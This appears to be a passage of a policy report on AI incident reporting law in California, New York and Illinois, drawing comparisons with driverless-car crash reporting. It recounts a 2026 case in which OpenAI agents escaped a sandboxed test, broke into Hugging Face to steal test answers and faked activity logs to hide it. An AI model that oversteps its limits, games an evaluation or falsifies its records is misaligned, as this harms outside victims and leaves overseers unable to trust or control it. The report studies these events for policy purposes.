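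Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had already updated the software for hand signals, but at the end of November it had no final fix for closed lanes.

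The state could act within days because it issues the permits that driverless cars need, but its ban applied only within the state, while the recalls applied nationally. A recall does not always solve the problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall prompted by cars that had driven past ramp-closure signs. In November NHTSA was also checking whether an earlier Waymo software update had failed to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations had happened after the update.

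The closed-lane incidents also show a weakness in the federal order. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or an injury, so the order would not have required it to report them. Manufacturers must separately tell NHTSA about safety defects, but they may recognise a defect only after several incidents. A rule that required frontier developers to report only incidents that caused harm would miss similar warnings.

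### Comparing news reports with compulsory ones

California's crash reports can also show how much people miss when they learn of AI incidents from the news. In a 2026 study at the machine-learning conference ICML, Abraham and colleagues compared the crash reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from media reports. The database held 1,200 incidents of all kinds by October 2025.

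The study's six phases describe how a type of AI harm develops, much as health officials describe the stages of an epidemic:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very infrequent for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
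| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents continue at a steady, high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor, and controls work |

A type of harm can also move back to an earlier phase if a control stops working. The researchers linked the phases to possible government responses, from early monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits.

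They had 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. They corrected for late reporting and, where they had the data, for miles driven. They then assigned each month a phase based on how its risk compared with the average and whether that risk was rising. They did the same with the DMV's collision reports, which they treated as the closest approximation to the truth, and compared the two sets of phases.

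The phases matched in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85. Some matches would happen by luck, just as two people guessing at random would sometimes give the same answer. Given how often each phase appeared in each series, the researchers expected 9.7% to match by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

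A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news-based phases matched the DMV's about as often as chance would predict.

Much of the disagreement came from the 46 months in which the database had no incidents. The DMV received at least one collision report every month, so these months, more than half of the total, could not have matched. Agreement was little better in the months the database did cover. Those that the researchers classed as "endemic and mitigated" from the news were spread almost evenly across five phases in the DMV data.

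Slow reporting does not explain the result. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation. A separate method for finding abrupt changes identified five in the DMV data and three in the database, and only two coincided.

The paper's stated period is January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but its calculations use 85. The mileage data covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so the researchers had to infer the phases for earlier months from raw counts, even in the data they used as the truth. These problems make the comparison's exact kappa less reliable, but they are unlikely to have hidden a close match.

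### What a knowledgeable reader could recover

The researchers then tried reading the database's reports instead of relying on statistics. They left out Tesla incidents, because a person had been supervising the car, and focused on California, where most of the driving took place. They assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on the amount of driving.

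They identified three events from the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016; the expansion of its competitor Cruise, which they dated from a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They matched the two Cruise events to major changes in the DMV data that the statistical analysis had not detected in the database. The match was approximate, since the nearest changes in the DMV data came in December 2021 and August 2023.

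This is weaker evidence than the kappa because the paper describes the researchers' own reading, not a test with an independent panel, and they already had the DMV results. Anyone who knew the history of driverless cars would also have known that Cruise was important. Still, the reading shows that a report's details can be more useful than its place in a count, so states have a reason to send federal responders a written account of an AI incident as well as its category. Abraham and colleagues see the framework as a way to structure expert judgement, not replace it.

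### The deepfake case

The researchers' second case was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. They had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, but no compulsory reports to compare them with. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches.

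The number of reported incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted figures rose a year earlier, in March 2022, and stayed above their long-term average for all 43 remaining months. The result held when the researchers varied their settings, but it could still be wrong because every version relied on the same news reports and the same rough measure of use. The six-phase rules gave the label "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers chose to change "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had lastingly reduced the risk.

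They argue that knowing the phase helps only if someone can act on it. Uber immediately suspended all its driverless operations after one of its test cars killed a person in 2018. People had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times, and no regulator could recall them. An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers is more like the Uber fleet, because the developer can switch it off. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, an incident report can still support a warning, but nobody can recall every copy.

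### Counting incidents without counting use

Over the period with mileage data, the number of driverless-car incidents in the database stayed about flat while the cars drove more, so the rate per million miles appeared to fall. The trend was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the cars became safer, but the number of incidents alone would not have shown even a possible improvement.

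The mileage itself may have been incomplete. According to the California State Assembly, test driving totaled just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, while Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles over a longer period beginning in 2023. If the study counted only test miles, it left out much of the driving. California's 2026 rules should help because they also require mileage reports for cars in public service.

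NHTSA does not want routine mileage reports. It describes its order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This approach is reasonable for an agency deciding whether to investigate a particular crash, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether driverless cars are becoming safer.

Health officials can calculate disease rates more easily because the census tells them how many people live in each state, whereas no census of AI use exists. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests estimating trends in harm and use separately, and found that this allowed meaningful analysis of conversational AI and self-harm even with imperfect public data. For frontier models, a state could ask each developer how many tasks its agents had carried out or how many hours they had run. Without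 such a figure, a rise from two reported incidents to four could mean that agents had become more dangerous or that companies were using twice as many of them.

News coverage can't replace compulsory reports either. Driverless cars crash on public streets in front of witnesses, yet the database had no incidents for more than half of the months compared. An AI agent that escapes its controls inside a company's own network may have no outside witnesses. News coverage is more useful for checking whether companies are reporting everything they should. NHTSA uses media stories this way, along with police reports and consumer complaints.

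## California's reporting law and the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state. The threshold for reporting is much higher than for driverless-car companies, which must report a crash even if nobody was hurt. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state.

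### Who must report, and by when

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later work on the model, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total.

Only large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, face a civil penalty for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in the final amendments, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A driverless-car company that withholds federal crash reports can face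 a penalty more than a hundred times as large for a related series of violations.

A frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction and need not be Cal OES. The wording seems broad enough to include a federal body such as the FBI, so a developer could send an urgent warning straight to a federal responder. But the developer has to work out whom to call, whereas a health department with a case of botulism always phones the same centre at the CDC.

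SB 53 requires Cal OES to ask only for the date, a plain description of the incident, whether it involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. To give those reasons, the developer has to classify the event before reporting it, unlike a laboratory with a positive Lyme test. The law doesn't require Cal OES to ask whether the model is still active or which outside systems it has reached, though it could presumably add those questions.

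Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's web page on SB 53, titled *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* after the law's formal name, directs them to the same confidential portal as developers. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The final amendments removed these assessments from the documents that companies had to publish. Cal OES keeps the summaries confidential and must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them.

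### What California may tell Washington

SB 53 lets Cal OES or the attorney general send reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or "the federal government", but does not require them to. Before sending a report, they must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law sets no deadline for sending reports and names no federal agency to receive them.

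The word "may" is not SB 53's main weakness, because states also notify the CDC voluntarily. But the states and the CDC have agreed on which agency a state epidemiologist should notify, what to include and how quickly to do it. SB 53 gives officials at Cal OES no such guidance. It also directs them to consider the risks of sending a report but not the danger of withholding one.

Cal OES's cybersecurity centre already shares threat intelligence with federal, local and private partners, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The centre's web page also links to the SB 53 portal. An official there would probably know someone in Washington to call about an urgent report, but making the call would depend on personal initiative.

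The permission to send reports to the federal government covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but it doesn't mention the summaries of risk from internal use. If one of those summaries contained an early warning, Cal OES would have no express permission to pass it on. An employee could sometimes warn a federal authority directly, because SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

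Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but a copy sent to a federal agency would be subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report doesn't have to mention events outside the law's definition of such incidents, so the first one could lawfully omit the Hugging Face breach.

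SB 53 also lets developers report to the federal government instead of California in some cases. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to comply with SB 53 by following the designated document, even if that document requires no report to California. A developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the federal standards violates state law. Cal OES could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that opt in. However, it might not learn of their incidents unless the federal recipient agreed to send it copies of the reports.

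### How the breach unfolded

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test, which they guessed that Hugging Face might hold. These dates come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards:

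| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in earlier training runs reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the cybersecurity test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system and shuts that system down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
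| 8 July | Agents in the tests begin to reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links that activity to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
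| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that did most of the hacking |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official discusses the breach at a legislative hearing |

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an independent investigation found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before the two companies made the connection.

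When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made the connection four days later, and it kept running the test until after the alert on 19 July. In the cyclosporiasis outbreak, the CDC could connect cases from several states because those states all reported to it, but nobody had that role in the Hugging Face breach. If a federal responder could have asked every frontier developer to check its own agents, it might have found the source sooner.

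A report under SB 53 would have come too late to help. If the 15 days had run from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. SB 53 could have produced a useful warning only if it had required OpenAI to report the earlier events. A report on the unauthorised internet access in late May would have been due around 10 June, a month before the breach. But a report on the compromised system OpenAI found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. To warn of an attack like this one, a state would need both a broader definition and a shorter deadline.

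OpenAI did tell some authorities voluntarily. According to a company spokesperson cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI.

### Which words excluded it

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, who is deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

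| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
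| Deception of the developer | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The breach caused too little harm to fall into the first three categories. The agents did behave in ways that the definition of catastrophic risk covers, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Stolen data could count toward the $1 billion damage threshold because SB 53 includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

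OpenAI had lost control of its models, and it would almost certainly have had to report the breach under the third category if that category's definition did not also require death or bodily injury.

The fourth category requires no injury, but it excludes deception that occurs during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion therefore covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and it describes what the agents did as unintended. KQED concluded that SB 53 expressly excluded this kind of test, which reads the exclusion too broadly.

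The independent investigators also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's technical report describes models that tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the company. The independent findings came out in late August, so Snow did not have them when he spoke to legislators.

The remaining requirement is that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents had cooperated to break into another company and had tried to hide some of their activity, which is good evidence that a worse incident was possible. A developer could still argue that stealing the answers to a test doesn't make 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage more likely. Cal OES's reading is defensible, but the text did not require it. Under SB 53 the developer has to make this judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in the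 answer. The Assembly's background paper left the fourth category out of its summary of reportable incidents.

SB 53 contains two different definitions of a critical safety incident, which shows how easily definitions can diverge, even within one law. The definition in its whistleblower chapter also covers tampering with or theft of model weights that damages property, even if no one is injured. The Hugging Face breach would not have met that definition either.

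### How much should be reportable?

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This aim is reasonable because AI companies suffer ordinary cyberattacks like any other business, and a separate California law already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. Developers also try to provoke bad behaviour in tests so that they can correct it. If they had to report it every time, they might run fewer tests, and Cal OES would receive many reports about events that had no effect outside a laboratory.

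The argument is much weaker for an event that reaches someone else's computers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED that the breach was the first very big example of an AI model breaking out in a way that harmed a third party. He compared it to the concurrent cyclosporiasis outbreak, saying that the lettuce supplier had withdrawn its product during the investigation, whereas OpenAI could not say that its models would not break out again. OpenAI chose to stop using the main model on 25 July, but SB 53 gave the state no power to order this.

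Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the thresholds for a report when SB 53 passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Because the threshold is so high, an honest company might file nothing for years, and Cal OES could not easily tell it from one that was hiding incidents.

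Other incidents besides the Hugging Face breach fell outside the definition. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures that Anthropic and Meta models had entered other organisations' systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of the hijacking only when Reuters reported it.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed his previous bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener has an interest in defending both bills, and nobody can check how the state would have applied SB 1047 because it never took effect.

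Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. No one has to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the breach. States can revise any disease definition at their annual meeting, but California's Legislature must pass a new law to change this one.

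California's legislators had no agreed definition of an AI incident to use when they wrote SB 53. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025, two months before Newsom signed the bill. The paper used a broad working definition that included both events that caused harm and near misses.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that happen while a company is training, evaluating or internally using a model. Together, these changes would almost certainly have made the Hugging Face breach reportable, and probably the internet access in May as well.

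Near misses could produce a huge number of reports. After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of its models' runs for signs of misbehaviour, and a duty to report every suspicious run would overwhelm any state office. Limiting the rule to plain facts, such as an agent getting into a computer outside its test, would eliminate nearly all of those reports.

GovAI makes five further recommendations:

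- Independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- More reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible.
- Rules on what data developers must preserve.
- Trials of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly.
- Plans to fix failures, with checks that companies carry them out and share the lessons.

The breach supports the first two particularly well. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Hugging Face did not know for four days whose models had attacked it, a delay that better identification of agents could have prevented.

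Legal protection for candid reporting would be harder to arrange in California. The attorney general can pass SB 53 reports to other authorities and is the only official who can enforce the law. In November he sued OpenAI over the breach, and that lawsuit might well lead other developers' lawyers to advise reporting as little as possible. A safe harbour could limit the use of a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving the attorney general free to use evidence he found elsewhere. Some victims would probably object to any protection for a company whose agents had attacked them.

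More reporting alone would not be enough. GovAI points out that the European rules under which OpenAI reported do not require an independent investigation or oblige companies to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### Plans to change the law

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that relies on companies to manage their own risks while the government checks their claims. They list the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years, and say the state will also have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state would do well to ensure this before deciding how to sort reports, because Cal OES will have no report to sort if the definition of an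 incident excludes the event.

Michael Chen, who helped write the report, has since joined Cal OES. Another of its writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. The contributors hope that California's experience will provide evidence for federal policy. So far, its main lesson about incident reporting is that a threshold based on injury misses the incidents that have occurred.

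California's government had by then started to reconsider the law. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that on 18 September the governor ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. Outside experts advised on the resulting recommendations, and the state also consulted Cal OES.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations on 18 November. They call for expanded incident reporting, state safety standards, and independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down a model. The state would gain powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to design its own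 successors.

With the shutdown power, California could act on reports as well as receive them. Many of the leading developers are based there, so it has more control over their models than most states would. It could restrict a dangerous model roughly as its DMV restricted Waymo by barring it from the state's freeways. It would still need help to find and warn victims in other states and abroad.

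Whether the expanded reporting rules would cover another breach like this one depends on the definition legislators choose. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on independent AI audits, wanted Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

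Newsom also asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). A national minimum with a broader definition of a reportable incident could have covered the breach. The October federal guidance would probably have classed the breach as a control incident, but the guidance is voluntary and came out three months after the breach.

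The breach offers no evidence of how Cal OES would use its discretion to forward incident reports to the federal government. SB 53 gives the office that discretion for critical safety incidents, and by its own reading the breach was not one. OpenAI therefore did not have to report it to the state, and Cal OES never had to decide whether to forward a report or which federal agency should get it.

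## New York and Illinois: more state laws and no common definition

A breach like the one at Hugging Face could also go unreported in New York and Illinois, because both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. They gave developers less time to report an incident and chose different kinds of office to receive the reports. The three states have no joint way to decide what the definition covers or to change it.

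### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined "safety incident" more broadly. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* explains that the term could include a model acting without a user's request if clear evidence showed a higher risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but the final version does not include the original definition. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

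New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The report goes to an office, now called DIGIT, in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not apply to an unreleased model that a company runs entirely elsewhere.

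DIGIT may share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include federal agencies and other states. In deciding whether to share a report, it may consider the incident's severity, any continuing risk and the need for agencies to coordinate. It may also consider trade secrets and security as reasons to withhold the report, which California officials must "strongly" consider. New York's law also lets DIGIT share companies' summaries of risk from internal use, which California's law does not expressly permit Cal OES to do.

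### What New York could add by rule

DIGIT can write rules to implement the Act, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to require reports of plain facts, such as an agent entering an outside company's computers, without a new law. A developer could argue in court that the legislature had already chosen a narrower definition.

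New York's visible preparations in 2026 mostly concerned registration and enforcement. In September, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that developers would have to register and follow guidelines from November. By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January, and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT does not appear to have proposed a rule to widen incident reporting. The office was new and got its first full-time employee only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

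Registration could still help a federal responder. Each large developer must name three people to answer inquiries from DIGIT or other government bodies, so the responder could get a phone number from New York during an incident. Large developers also share the cost of administering the law, so DIGIT doesn't have to rely on federal grants that an unrelated dispute could cut off. Illinois has both provisions too.

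Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responded to New York's regulation in October with a memo that calls for much broader reporting. They argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, and that the state should look at how autonomously a system works, what tools it has and where people use it. They also want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may never learn what other people's copies do.

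This would make AI incident reporting more like disease reporting, including the problem that some people who must report don't know the rules, because New York would have to reach many companies instead of a handful. Matias and Zhang propose making reports less burdensome to file, and warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

Their memo also argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. This is a practical concern because the OpenAI agents faked parts of their activity logs. A state that received only the developer's description of an incident could unknowingly repeat the agent's false account.

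### Two recipients in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

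The Illinois attorney general is also the only official who can sue for penalties under the Act, so every report goes directly to the official who could sue whoever filed it. In New York, DIGIT receives reports first and is only required to consider forwarding them to the attorney general.

Either Illinois office may send an incident report to the federal government. As in California, officials must strongly consider the risks of doing so, and the permission doesn't mention the summaries of risk from internal use. Illinois also encourages developers to report incidents involving general-purpose models below the computing threshold, a small step towards what Matias and Zhang recommend.

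The Act sets start dates for some duties but not for incident reporting. Independent audits of frontier developers, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois is the first state to require, begin in 2028. Under the state's default rule for laws without a start date, incident reporting should begin on 1 January 2027 if legislators passed the bill before June 2026.

### The three laws compared

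The statutes bear out AEI's view that incident reporting is common to the three laws, as far as the basic duty and the definition go, but the deadlines and recipients differ:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California |
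| What they must report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | The same four kinds |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS and the attorney general |
| Where officials may send it | Legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government |
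| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Copy to the state if a developer follows a federal standard instead | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| First yearly report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Reporting duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |

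Like California, New York and Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of their own reporting duty. If all three accepted the same one, a developer could file a single federal report. But Illinois can only accept a federal standard that requires independent audits as well as incident reports, so one that satisfied California and New York might not satisfy Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also describes this condition.

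### One event under three definitions

Suppose that in March 2027 a frontier developer asks an agent to repair some internal software. Without being told to, the agent uses a password it found to enter a supplier's computers and copy files. Nobody is hurt and the losses are small. The model has a link to New York, so all three laws apply.

If the agent doesn't try to hide what it did, the developer doesn't have to report the event to any of the three states. Nobody has tampered with the model's weights, and the harm is far below the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer has lost control of the agent, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The event would probably be a control incident under the voluntary federal guidance.

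Suppose the agent also altered its activity log during ordinary work to deceive the developer. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception wouldn't apply, but the developer would still have to decide whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides at noon on Monday 1 March that it does, it must report to DIGIT, IEMA-OHS and the Illinois attorney general by noon on Thursday 4 March. Cal OES might not receive a report until 16 March. None of the four offices would have to tell the federal government, and the three laws wouldn't require the developer to warn the supplier.

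The states could also disagree about whether the second event qualifies, even though they would be applying the same wording. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, but that decision does not bind New York. Lyme disease counts diverged similarly when New York and Massachusetts applied a national definition using their own methods.

New York's original definition might have covered even the first event. Because the agent acted without a request, the developer would have had to report the event if there was demonstrable evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm. Assessing that evidence would still have required judgement, but the event would not have had to involve deception or an injury.

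### What a federal agency would receive

If every office in the second example forwarded its report, a federal agency could receive four reports of one event, some nearly two weeks after the others. Developers in New York and Illinois can also file amended reports. None of the laws requires a shared reference number, so agency staff would have to work out from the descriptions that the reports all concerned the same agent. Disease cases are easier to handle because the CDC can generally assign each one to the state where the patient lives. An AI incident may involve a developer in California, a data centre in Texas and a victim in New York.

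The yearly state reports would not give a reliable national count either. They contain anonymised, combined information, so readers may not be able to tell whether two states have counted the same event. If California, New York and Illinois each reported two incidents, the national total could be anything from two to six. Illinois's first report may also cover two years, while California's covers one.

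A federal agency that received no report would have even less information, because it could not tell why. There might have been no incident, or the incident might have fallen outside the definition. The developer might have decided that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased, or a state might have received a report and not forwarded it.

More state laws would not necessarily help. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicts that many states will adopt the existing frameworks wholesale, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on frontier AI. If those states copied the incident definition, developers would report the second event to more offices but still wouldn't have to report the first to anyone.

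### How the states coordinate

On 4 September 2026, the legislators who wrote the three states' laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, jointly called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that this would not replace government action. The appeal did not create any arrangement between the state offices that receive incident reports.

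In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed something closer to such an arrangement, in which states could exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would suit DIGIT, which sits inside a financial regulator and can share reports with other governments. But the reports might flow mainly from New York to other states, because the California and Illinois laws do not expressly mention sending reports to another state's office.

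No organisation appears to do for AI incidents what the CSTE does for disease. A council of the state AI offices could not change the definition by vote, because the current one is written into three statutes. It could still agree on how to interpret difficult phrases, which questions to include on the reporting form and how to number incidents. So few offices are involved that they could probably start with a regular phone call.

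### Can the states learn from their differences?

Different state laws could show which rules work best before Congress sets a national rule. One objection, published in Lawfare, is that states seldom design their policy "experiments" with a testable hypothesis and a plan to analyse the results, and that laws tend to stay on the books even if they don't work. New York and Illinois have a partial safeguard because their yearly reports must include any recommended changes to the law.

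The states will probably learn little about the threshold from their current differences, because all three use the same one. Their deadlines differ, but many developers will have to report the same incident in all three states. A company may have already prepared a report for New York by the time it writes to Cal OES, so it would be hard to tell what effect California's longer deadline had.

New York could run a better test if DIGIT used its rulemaking power to require a report whenever an agent enters an outside company's computers without permission. Officials could then classify each report under both the broad rule and the existing definition, much as Nova Scotia did with its Lyme disease records. After a year or two, they would know how many events the existing definition excluded and how many of those were worth knowing about.

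## Who in the federal government receives AI incident reports in late 2026

A state official who wanted to forward an AI incident report to the federal government in December 2026 would have to decide where to send it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, NIST, the NSA and CISA have each asked AI companies to tell them about incidents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating some of the companies. The four requests for incident reports were not sent to state offices, and no federal reporting law requires developers to comply with them.

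### The Super Intelligence Force

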